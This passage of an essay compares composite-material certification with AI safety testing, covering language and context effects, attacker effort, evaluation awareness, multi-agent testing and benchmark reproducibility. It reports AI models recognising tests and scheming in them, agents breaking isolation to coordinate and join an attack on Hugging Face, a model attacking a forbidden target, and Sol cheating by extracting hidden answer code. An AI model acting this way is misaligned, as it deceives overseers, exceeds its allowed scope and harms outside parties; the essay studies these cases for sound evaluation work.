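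Strength also falls gradually with temperature until the resin starts to soften at its glass transition temperature. To find that temperature, the laboratory bends a sample back and forth once a second while heating it by 5°C a minute, and notes when its stiffness begins to drop steeply. Moisture lowers the transition temperature, so the laboratory tests wet samples as well as dry ones. Tomblin and colleagues recommend a maximum operating temperature at least 50°F (28°C) below the wet glass transition. A material for use at 180°F therefore needs a wet glass transition of 230°F (110°C) or more.

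Between tested temperatures, engineers may draw a straight line. A temperature of 150°F is 80 of the 110 degrees from 70°F to 180°F, so the dry B-basis value there is

87.0 − (87.0 − 69.5) × 80/110 = 74.3 ksi

(Tomblin and colleagues print 75.8 ksi for this example, but their own formula gives 74.3.)

Estimating the wet value at 150°F requires an extra assumption, because the plan includes no wet coupons at room temperature. Tomblin and colleagues assume that moisture lowers strength by the same 15.4 ksi at room temperature as at 180°F. That gives 71.6 ksi for wet material at room temperature and 58.9 ksi at 150°F. If moisture lowered strength by the same percentage instead, the values would be 67.7 and 57.8 ksi. The choice makes little difference at 150°F because both interpolations end at the same measured hot-wet value. Engineers who have tested heat and moisture together don't need to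 know whether the two effects add or multiply.

Tomblin and colleagues say nobody should use the material above the tested temperature range without new tests, because its properties can drop unexpectedly. Extending the straight line to 230°F would give a wet B-basis value of 46 ksi, but a material with its wet glass transition at that temperature would already be softening and could be far weaker.

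The plan also includes tests for unexpected sensitivities. Epoxy composites have historically not proved sensitive to fluids other than water, but the laboratory still soaks some coupons in jet fuel for about 500 hours and exposes others to hydraulic fluid or a solvent for 60 to 90 minutes. It then measures their shear strength, which should reveal chemical damage because it depends heavily on the resin. The laboratory tests only five coupons from a single batch for each fluid, which is enough to detect a large loss of strength but not a small one. If the loss is large, engineers must evaluate the material again.

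Even with all these tests, Chavez-Salas warns that NCAMP's data may not cover every environment a project needs.

### Language as a condition

For a language model, the corresponding conditions include the conversation's language, the context length (how much text the model must take into account at once), its tools and internet access, how long it works without supervision, and whether the user is hostile.

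Language is the easiest to express as a ratio. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, reports how four models did on a multiple-choice exam in several languages, with each model's result in English set to 100%:

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
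| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

All four models come from one company, yet Haiku loses almost nine times as much in Yoruba as Fable does. A reduction factor measured on one model would be badly wrong for another.

It would also go out of date quickly. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* listed Yoruba at 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 52.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The figures have improved since then, perhaps partly because the two versions use different translated question sets.

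Safety arguments also depend on failure rates, which can rise much more than these ratios suggest. Suppose a model answers 99% of English questions correctly and keeps 98.5% of that score in Yoruba. Its accuracy falls only to 97.5%, but its error rate rises from 1% to 2.5%. With the same ratio, a model with 80% accuracy in English would see its error rate rise only from 20% to 21.2%. The factor for failures therefore depends on the model's accuracy in English. Small scoring choices also matter at the top of the table. Anthropic leaves out questions that its safety filters blocked or that went unanswered, up to 1.7% of the total for each score, which is more than Fable's whole loss in Yoruba.

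*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) helps explain why the ratio varies between models. It finds that models do better in languages with more resources (coefficient 0.77), and that this effect is weaker in larger models (interaction term −0.27) and in models that reason before they answer (−0.20). Anthropic ran its tests at the highest effort setting, so a customer who chose a lower one might see a larger loss.

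The gap also depends on the kind of model. In *MGAL* (2026), a set of long-context tests, large open-source models matched closed ones in higher-resource languages but fell clearly behind in lower-resource ones.

All of these tests measure ability. The effect of lower ability on safety has to be measured separately, because even its direction is uncertain. A model that understands Yoruba poorly might fail to recognise a harmful request, or it might recognise the request but be less useful to the person making it.

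### Do the effects of language and length multiply?

In *One ruler to measure them all*, Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025) varied language and context length together, using models that are now old. They hid sentences containing numbers in book-length texts in 26 languages and asked the models to find the numbers. At about 8,000 tokens, average accuracy was 11 points higher in the five languages with the largest Wikipedias than in the five with the smallest. At 128,000 tokens, the gap was 34 points.

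If the effects of language and text length on accuracy multiplied, the weaker languages would keep the same percentage of the stronger languages' score at every length. The 11-point gap would then stay the same or shrink as scores fell, but it tripled. Applying separate factors for language and length would therefore have greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on long texts in the weaker languages.

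The result could be different for failure rates. Suppose errors in the stronger languages rose from 5% on short texts to 15.5% on long ones. Given the gaps that Kim and colleagues measured, errors in the weaker languages would then rise from 16% to 49.5%, which is about 3.2 times the rate in the stronger languages at both lengths. Finding the right scale would require testing long texts in the weaker languages, and that test would leave little need for the factors.

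*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) reports another interaction. Models generally answer a question better when they are given the passage that contains the answer, but the passage helps less in lower-resource languages. A developer who supplied documents to make up for a model's weak knowledge would therefore get the least benefit in the languages where that knowledge was weakest.

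The worst condition is also hard to guess. On the longer texts, Kim and colleagues found that average accuracy was highest in Polish, at 88%. English came sixth with 83.9%, and Chinese was fourth from the bottom with 62.1%, although models have plenty of Chinese text to learn from. On the longest texts, one model, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, scored 67% in English and 92% in Polish. A developer who had tested only English and the languages with the fewest resources would have missed the problem in Chinese.

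Interpolation needs a scale on which similar conditions lie close together. Temperature is such a scale, but there is none for languages such as Spanish and Yoruba, and the Chinese result shows that the amount of available text is a poor substitute. Context length can be measured in tokens, but the same text yields different token counts in different models. A Tamil document that Kim and colleagues used came to 42,124 tokens for Google's Gemini and 103,990 for Alibaba's Qwen. A reduction factor for "100,000 tokens" would therefore apply to very different amounts of text depending on the model.

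Small changes in the instructions can also cause sudden drops in accuracy. When Kim and colleagues told the models that they could answer "none" if the text contained no matching number, the models became much less accurate on long texts because they often answered "none" even when the number was there.

### Limits that a developer can enforce

The operating limit is easier to copy than the knockdown factor. A developer can cut off conversations at the longest context it has tested, refuse to support untested languages, or restrict the model to certain tools. Software can enforce some of these limits more strictly than an airline can control the heat and moisture its aircraft are exposed to. The context limit is also a little like moisture equilibrium, because it caps how much text can build up and lets the developer test the worst case directly.

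Long autonomous work has no such natural cap. If a model had a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in each hour, independently of other hours, a 24-hour task would fail 2.4% of the time and a 200-hour task 18%. In practice, an early mistake can affect everything that follows, and a model that saves notes to files can carry on after its context is full. A developer that has tested only day-long tasks is extrapolating if it lets the model run for a week.

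The effect of new tools is even harder to capture with a factor. A model without internet access attacks outside computers at a rate of zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero, whatever the rate would be with access.

Measures meant to reduce failures don't have a stable factor either, as the uneven effect of OpenAI's approval policy on Sol and Astra showed.

### Users who search for failures

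A hostile user changes which requests a model receives, whereas the conditions discussed so far change how often it fails on the requests it happens to receive. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 always makes a model give dangerous instructions and the rest never do. Ordinary users who send prompts at random get a failure rate of one in 100,000, while an attacker who has found such a prompt gets 100%. The ratio of the attacker's rate to the ordinary rate reflects how rare these prompts are. If a developer made them ten times rarer, the model would be safer, but the ratio would be ten times larger.

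An average over a collection of known attacks is little better, because it describes a user who picks attacks at random. Real attackers keep the attacks that work and can share them. Chang and colleagues found that the prompts that worked best against one model worked almost as often against separately trained models.

A more useful quantity is the effort needed to cause a failure, such as the hours a skilled attacker takes to get a specified kind of dangerous answer. Manufacturers of safes already rate their products this way, by how many minutes a safe withstands an expert with specified tools. Like the stress in a coupon test, effort rises until something fails, so each attempt produces a number instead of only a pass or fail.

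The usual statistics would then apply. If a developer hired 29 attackers who worked independently, the shortest of their times would be a distribution-free T90. With 95% confidence, at least 90% of attackers from the same population would need that long or longer. Attackers who gave up after 40 hours would still count, because their times are at least 40 hours.

But a T90 gives weak assurance for a public chatbot. If 1,000 such people attack it, up to 100 may succeed sooner, and the first to publish a working prompt cuts everyone else's effort to a few seconds. Hired testers may also be less skilled than the attackers who matter most, and attackers improve as new methods appear, whereas a material doesn't get weaker when somebody learns how to break a coupon. An effort rating would need a date, a description of the attackers and their tools, and a new test whenever a better method became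 public.

The effort an attack takes also depends on the service around the model. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 693 attempts. A program that makes one attempt per second can make that many in under 12 minutes. If the company closes accounts after ten suspicious requests, the attacker needs about 70 accounts. Someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't face this limit, so a rating for the company's website wouldn't apply to the same model on the attacker's own computer.

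### When the model recognises the test

Unlike coupons, language models can behave differently because they are being tested, and they can often tell when they are, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 of real use, using questions such as whether the output would go to a user or an evaluator. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the same company's older ones.

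Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they regard these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. The limit holds only if the models answered honestly. The real conversations came from public collections, which probably differ from any one company's traffic.

Models also bring up being tested unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in a test in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Developers therefore can't assume that an early version and the finished model will be equally aware of being tested.

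A model's written output isn't enough to tell how much it has noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a signal of awareness in the activations of six open-weight models. In every model, at least one layer distinguished test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues used. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which responses would show it. Artificially strengthening the signal in four of the models could make them mention tests more often.

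A model's awareness that it is being tested matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. Li and colleagues cite several experiments, including Anthropic's on its own models, in which altering internal signals of awareness changed safety-related behaviour. A model might behave well because it infers that someone is watching, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A knockdown factor for awareness would therefore need a direction as well as a size, and both could differ between tests.

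The cautious assumption is that a model never fails when it recognises a test. Only the tests it mistook for real use then count as evidence. If a model passed 10,000 independent tests but recognised 80% of them, the developer would have 2,000 useful passes, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 0.15%. This correction assumes that the unrecognised tests are typical of real use and that the developer knows what share of tests the model recognised. Counting only the tests where the model says it is being tested would probably underestimate that share.

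The simplest of several proposed remedies is to tell the model that it is talking to real users, but *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models given this instruction still estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being tested. With no instruction, their estimates were about as high or higher.

OpenAI researchers suggested taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having the new model write its own. The situation is realistic, but the earlier replies retain traces of the model that wrote them. Li and colleagues found that these traces influenced how test-like a conversation seemed, even after they replaced the last nine messages.

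Developers can also weaken the internal signal of awareness during a test. This requires access to the model's activations, which outside evaluators often lack. Strong interference can also damage the model. One of the models that Heidari and colleagues altered sometimes returned empty responses. The developer would then be testing a model that differs from the one it releases.

Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of awareness next to each safety result, so that readers can judge how far to trust the result. The measure may show that a result shouldn't count at all. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one leading model because it mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable. Similarly, a materials laboratory throws out a coupon that broke at the tab. The laboratory can cut another coupon from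 the panel, but the evaluator has to devise a test that the model won't recognise before trying again.

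## Do results on small parts carry over to the whole system?

A valid coupon test measures the strength of a small, flat piece of laminate. A wing made of the same laminate also has bolt holes, curved corners, joints and stiffeners, and it can break at any of them under a load the flat piece would carry. Aircraft companies therefore test in stages, starting with many coupons and ending with a few complete structures. Engineers call this the building-block approach.

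### From coupons to a complete structure

MIL-HDBK-3F's *Building Block Approach for Composite Structures*, a chapter from an older edition of the composites handbook, suggests how many specimens to test at each level. These are its numbers for military production aircraft, for structure whose failure would destroy the aircraft:

| Level | Typical specimen | What it adds | Suggested number |
|---|---|---|---|
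| Coupon | Flat strip, with or without a hole | Scatter in the material, effects of heat and moisture | 40 per type of test, from 5 lots |
| Element | One joint or stiffener | Local shape, bolts | 6 of each design |
| Subcomponent | Box beam or cylinder | Several paths for the load, load shifting around damage | 10 |
| Component | Large section with its true curves | Combined loads, long use with damage | 9 |
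| Full-scale structure | Airframe under simulated air loads | Check on the calculated loads everywhere | 3 |

The FAA's *Composite Aircraft Structure* (2009), an advisory circular, also lists structural details, such as cut-outs, between elements and subcomponents.

Only the number of coupon tests has a statistical basis. MIL-HDBK-3F calls the number of tests at higher levels "somewhat arbitrary" and attributes it to experience, judgement and cost. Three full-scale tests cannot support a claim about 99% of aircraft, so engineers need another reason to trust the result.

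That reason is a computer model of the structure. Engineers put the coupon results into the model and use it to predict how an element will stretch and where it will break. They then build the element, cover it with strain gauges and load it. If the prediction is wrong, they correct the model or the design, or repeat some of the smaller tests. Once the predictions are good enough, they use the model to design the next, larger specimen. When they test a complete structure, they are mainly checking a model that has already made good predictions for several smaller specimens.

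The FAA accepts this as proof of strength if the larger tests show that the model predicts local strains adequately, and the model gives a positive margin of safety everywhere. Usually the manufacturer must also have tested similar designs to ultimate load. A manufacturer without a validated model has to load the component beyond ultimate load, because the one component it tests may be stronger than most. In the earlier compression example, the B-basis value was 0.886 of the mean, so a component of average strength would have to carry 1/0.886 = 1.13 times ultimate load to show that one with B-basis strength would survive ultimate load.

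### What flat coupons miss

The fibres in a laminate run along its layers, and only resin holds the layers together. Pulling a flat coupon along its fibres hardly tests the resin, but a load that straightens a curved flange pulls the layers apart. MIL-HDBK-3F warns that the hardest loads to analyse are those that arise "insidiously" in complete structures, because engineers often treat them as secondary and model them less accurately. A stiffener can also peel away from the skin. When the chapter was written, analysts could not reliably predict this peeling and could not account for how bolts tilt in a joint.

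Damage is another reason to test larger specimens. A dropped tool usually does the most harm at the edge of an access hole or over a stiffener, and a plain coupon has neither. Manufacturing defects in large parts also often take a different form from those in coupons.

According to the handbook, the building-block approach still assumes that fibres are as strong in a component as in a coupon and that their strength varies by the same amount, so an allowable gives the same confidence for both. That last step is doubtful, because the 99% in an A-basis value refers to the material and not to whole components. Suppose exactly 99% of a material meets its A-basis value, and a component has 100 equally stressed places whose strengths vary independently. The chance that all 100 meet it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Places in a real component often share a batch, which makes the chance higher, and the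 factor of safety covers small shortfalls.

### Two large tests

The approach worked well for the tail of Boeing's 777. MIL-HDBK-3F reports that the coupon data covered about 25 arrangements of layers and up to 16 batches of material. Boeing then ran 305 subcomponent tests, including 110 on major bolted joints, 90 on rib details and 26 on stiffened panels in compression.

Boeing next built most of a horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and struck it hard enough to leave barely visible damage. It applied the loads of 100,000 flights, or two service lives, with an extra 15% to allow for scatter in fatigue life. Ultrasonic scans found no harmful growth in the damage. Boeing later sawed into the front and rear spars and cut through a piece of stiffened skin, and the stabiliser still carried about 70% of limit load. Boeing then repaired it and loaded it until it broke, which happened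 above the required load. Engineers had predicted the failure of the skin panel from tests on panels with five stiffeners.

This is good evidence that results can carry over from panels to a tail. But Boeing already had experience with similar stabilisers, and an unfamiliar design might have been harder to predict. The handbook says Boeing's next programme would skip the pre-production stabiliser unless the materials or the design changed significantly.

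The Airbus A380 did less well. In February 2006 its wing broke in a full-scale test at about 1.45 times limit load, just short of the required 1.5, and Airbus had to strengthen it. An error of about 3% is a good result for the analysis and the smaller tests, but Airbus found the error only when it tested a full-size wing to failure.

### A cautious strength value and an unsafe structure

Even if a structure has no holes or joints and fails exactly as its coupons do, designing with a low strength value doesn't guarantee a low chance of failure. *Cutting the Double Loop* (del Rosario, Fenrich and Iaccarino, 2018) shows this with a hollow tube under tension. The material's strength is normally distributed with a mean of 600 megapascals and a standard deviation of 60. The load has a mean of 100 meganewtons and a standard deviation of 10.

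With unlimited coupons, the A-basis value would be 600 − 2.326 × 60 = 460 megapascals. Applying the factor of safety of 1.5 to the mean load gives the tube's cross-section:

area = 1.5 × 100/460 = 0.326 square metres

The tube fails if the load exceeds the strength times the area. Strength times area minus load has a mean of 95.5 meganewtons and a standard deviation of 22.0, so failure begins 4.35 standard deviations below the mean. The probability of failure is about 7 in a million.

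Whether this is safe enough depends on the target chance of failure. If 1% were acceptable, the tube would contain 40% more material than it needed. If the target were one in ten million, the tube would be about 70 times too likely to fail and would need 18% more material. In del Rosario and colleagues' simulations with limited numbers of coupons, the tube likewise had too much material for the loose target and a chance of failure orders of magnitude too high for the strict one. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) also finds that safety factors and basis values usually make designs too heavy but can make them unreliable.

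An allowable gives only one point on the strength distribution. The material in the first section's example had a mean strength of 100, a standard deviation of 5 and an allowable of 88.4. A material with a mean of 111.6 and a standard deviation of 10 has the same allowable, so a designer who saw only that number would treat the two alike. But at the example's limit stress of 58.9, the more variable material would fail about 7 times in 100 million, while the other would practically never fail.

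The tube example makes aircraft design look worse than it is, because it treats the average load as the limit load, while designers use the highest load they expect in service. If the limit load were a load exceeded only 1% of the time, the chance of failure would drop to about 3 in 100 million, which meets the strict target. Del Rosario and colleagues also acknowledge that the regulated method was never meant to control failure probability. Their example shows that a designer can follow the rule without knowing how likely the structure is to fail.

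For some properties, it isn't clear whether a high or a low value is the cautious assumption. Suppose two straps side by side share a load of 100 kilonewtons in proportion to their stiffness. The designer assumes that the left strap is 20% less stiff than the right one and calculates that it carries 44 kilonewtons. If it is actually 20% stiffer, it carries 55. Assuming a high stiffness instead would be cautious for the left strap but could underestimate the load on the right one. *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026) makes the general point that when a structure can fail in several ways, there may be no single set of values that is cautious for all of them.

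A cautious value from coupon tests supports a claim about a whole structure only if three conditions hold. A lower value of the measured property must make every relevant failure more likely. Any way the structure could fail must have been covered by the coupon tests or later tests. The other margins must be large enough to allow for variation in the load and for material weaker than the allowable.

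### Putting the margin in the probability

del Rosario and colleagues propose to keep the whole estimated distribution of strength and calculate the structure's reliability from it. They then add a margin to the required reliability:

estimated reliability ≥ required reliability + p

The designer chooses p so that, with a stated confidence such as 95%, the estimate is too high by less than p. Testing more coupons improves the estimate and shrinks p towards zero. With an A-basis value, by contrast, even unlimited testing left the tube with the wrong amount of material for either target.

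With few coupons, the required reliability plus p can exceed 1, and no design can meet that requirement. This happened in some simulated samples of fewer than 50 coupons when the target was one failure in ten million. Del Rosario and colleagues seem right to regard it as a useful warning that the data can't support the target, and a designer who uses an allowable doesn't get that warning.

The method corrects only for the limited number of coupons. It still depends on choosing the right distribution, and it can't account for a failure that nobody put in the model, so it doesn't replace the larger tests.

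### Possible levels for AI

Other industries use the building-block approach too, with different numbers and kinds of tests, according to CompositesWorld's *Composites testing as part of a building block approach, Part 2*. AI developers would have to choose levels that match the ways their systems fail. One possibility is:

| Level | What the developer tests | Failures that may first appear |
|---|---|---|
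| Single skill | Short tasks with a clear answer | Missing knowledge, faulty reasoning |
| Model with its harness | Long tasks with tools and memory | Early mistakes that spread, harmful use of tools |
| Model with safeguards | The product that customers use | Requests that get past both the model and the filters |
| Many agents | Models that can affect each other's work | Shared mistakes, coordinated misbehaviour |

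The harness is the software around a model in a test, including its prompts, tools, memory handling and scoring. An agent is a model that uses such software to work through a task on its own.

The failure rates of separate parts don't determine the failure rate of the whole system. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of a certain kind of request, and a filter tested separately misses 1% of harmful answers. If the two fail independently, a harmful answer gets past the filter for one request in 10,000. But if the same unusual wording causes both to fail, the rate could be as high as one in 100. The developer has to test the model and filter together to find the actual rate.

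### Short cyber tasks and long attacks

AISI's cybersecurity tests offer some evidence on whether single skills predict performance on longer work. AISI uses its narrow tests to estimate the length of task a model can complete by itself. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded that trend.

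Both models also did well on a harder kind of test, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. So models that were unusually good at short tasks were also good at the long one. The difference between the two scores is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better at it, because with ten attempts each, two equally good models would show a gap at least that wide about 37% of the time.

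Predicting the success rate is much harder. If the 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, Mythos Preview's 60% success rate would imply that it succeeds at 98.4% of steps, since 0.984³² is about 0.6. At that rate, it would complete a seven-step attack 89% of the time. AISI also ran a seven-step test, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview completed it in only 3 of 10 attempts, so the number of steps is evidently a poor measure of difficulty.

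The same calculation shows why short tests can hide large differences. GPT-5.5's 30% corresponds to 96.3% per step, only two points below Mythos Preview, so the two would look almost the same on a test of single steps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes a similar problem. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview were close to their maximum score, so they could hardly show that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

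Results also depend on the harness and its limits. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that older models such as GPT-4o stop making progress on the 32-step attack early, while the newest ones keep completing steps beyond a million tokens. A test with a small token budget would therefore miss much of what the newer models can do.

Even the 32-step test isn't equivalent to breaking a complete wing. AISI says its simulations lack active defenders and don't penalise a model for setting off security alerts. Success shows that the model can attack small, poorly defended networks once it has access, but not that it can attack well-defended ones.

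### Would tests of single agents have revealed the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity tasks to do separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how they would be scored. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, so the counts are approximate.

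Tests of single agents could have revealed part of the problem. METR says the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks by accident, and that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. A developer can give one agent an impossible task and see whether it cheats. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, also attacked a forbidden target in more than half of its runs in the OpenAI test described earlier.

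The cooperation would have been much harder to predict. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. An agent working alone has no group to help, so a test of single agents can't measure how often it would risk its own task for others.

Groups also spread rare discoveries. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would find a way to contact the others. A developer who tested 100 agents separately would have about a 90% chance of missing this. At the same rate per agent, about ten of 10,000 agents working at once would find it, and the others could then learn from them.

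For the same reason, the 700 out of 1,200 isn't a failure rate of 58%. OpenAI had set up what should have been thousands of tests of single agents, but the isolation failed and the agents read each other's messages. Their decisions therefore weren't independent, and the episode is closer to one failed test of a large group than to 700 failed tests of single agents.

To test groups properly, a developer would have to count each group, not each agent, as one sample. By the formula for a distribution-free T90, if 29 independent groups ran without a failure, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of such groups fail. That is a rather weak claim, and at 1,200 agents per group, supporting it would take 34,800 agents.

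Aircraft companies avoid this expense at the upper levels by using models to predict how a large structure will behave from tests of smaller ones. AI developers would need a similar way to predict a group's behaviour from tests of single agents and small groups. They could predict what ten agents will do together, check the prediction, and then try a hundred. Until such predictions succeed, good results from single agents are weak evidence that a thousand of them will be safe together.

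## Are AI measurements repeatable enough to publish as reference values?

A handbook value is useful only if a second competent laboratory testing the same thing would get nearly the same number. Developers need this agreement to predict a large system's behaviour from small tests or to rely on another company's results. Materials laboratories use standard test methods to achieve it, but AI testing has few of them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

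### Scatter within and between laboratories

Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test with the same equipment and procedure. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories test the same material. With each expressed as a standard deviation,

reproducibility² = repeatability² + (variation between laboratories)²

In an invented example, coupons from one batch vary within a laboratory with a standard deviation of 3 ksi, and the laboratories' long-run averages vary with a standard deviation of 4 ksi. The reproducibility standard deviation is √(9 + 16) = 5 ksi. Two single results from different laboratories will differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × 5 = 13.9 ksi in 95% of cases. If each laboratory averages eight coupons, this limit falls only to 11.5 ksi, because averaging doesn't remove the difference between laboratories.

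A coupon breaks only once, so repeat tests need new coupons, and their results always include some variation in the material. A model can attempt the same task many times. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of AI agents by government institutes. On one set of 79 cybersecurity tasks, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not in others. Its success rate over the whole set was much steadier, because chance successes and failures on single tasks mostly cancelled out. Five attempts per task gave almost as precise an average as ten.

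### Three institutes test one model

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same public tests on Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) gives their scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The last row is calculated from those scores.

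| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |
| Standard deviation between institutes | 3.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The American and Singaporean teams put the same eight worked examples in their GSM8K prompts, but Singapore's first result implied an error rate of 10.1%, nearly three times the American 3.6%. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much they let the model write before cutting it off.

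The three teams' agreement after debugging is weaker evidence than it looks. They searched for mistakes because their results differed, so they would not have noticed a mistake that all three shared. A stricter study would have each laboratory submit its final result before seeing the others' results.

On SQuAD 2.0 the teams chose different prompts on purpose. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the British team's. The gap shows how much the procedure matters, but not how closely the institutes would have agreed if they had all followed the same one.

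The later exercise on agents adds little evidence about agreement between institutes. Three members of the network ran its cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), but the main statistical model has no term for which institute ran a test. Singapore ran most of the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The 2024 pilot is therefore more informative, even though it used an AI model that is now old and tests that were already too easy.

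### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

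| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting barely changes the score. With the Standard harness, scores range over 45 points, and the model does better with no reasoning than with a little. A single published score for Astra on this test could therefore be accurate at almost any value from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on the harness and effort setting.

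OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness underrates its models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its point is sound because its products use both settings. The FAA asks for coupons made with production processes for a similar reason. ARC Prize defends its harness as a way to compare all companies' models under the same minimal conditions.

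ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, much as a materials handbook lists dry and wet strengths separately. The labels help only if people include them when they quote the scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside Sol's 7.8%, a comparison TNW had itself made, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score.

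### What to do with a test that the model cheated on

Two people can also score the same set of runs differently. METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon depended on what METR did with such runs:

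| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

If METR discarded these runs, as a materials laboratory discards a coupon that broke at the tab, its estimate of Sol's time horizon would be 71 hours, with an interval from less than two working days to more than five working years. The interval is so wide because METR would have no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

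Discarding the runs in which a model cheated may also bias the result. Tabs come off mostly for reasons unrelated to the strength of the laminate, but a model may cheat mainly on tasks that it can't solve honestly. Discarding those runs would then remove mostly failures and make the horizon too long. Counting them as failures could make it too short, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if there had been no shortcut.

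An evaluator would do better to close the loophole and run the task again, although this takes time and the model may find another one. The evaluator should still publish how often the model cheated, because that rate itself matters to a safety argument. METR believes the rate depends not only on the model but also on the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, and it considers none of its three time horizons robust.

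### Faulty questions

A laboratory can follow a test procedure perfectly and still get a wrong score if the questions are bad. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and a program grades each solution by running tests on it. Three experts had already reviewed each problem to clean up an earlier version of the set.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined the 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that it didn't specify.

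Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the set. A model that solved every other problem but none of these would score 83.6%, and the best published score was 80.9%. Faults in the test could therefore account for most of the best model's failures. The audit covered only problems that were hard for a model, so it would have missed most tests that accept wrong solutions.

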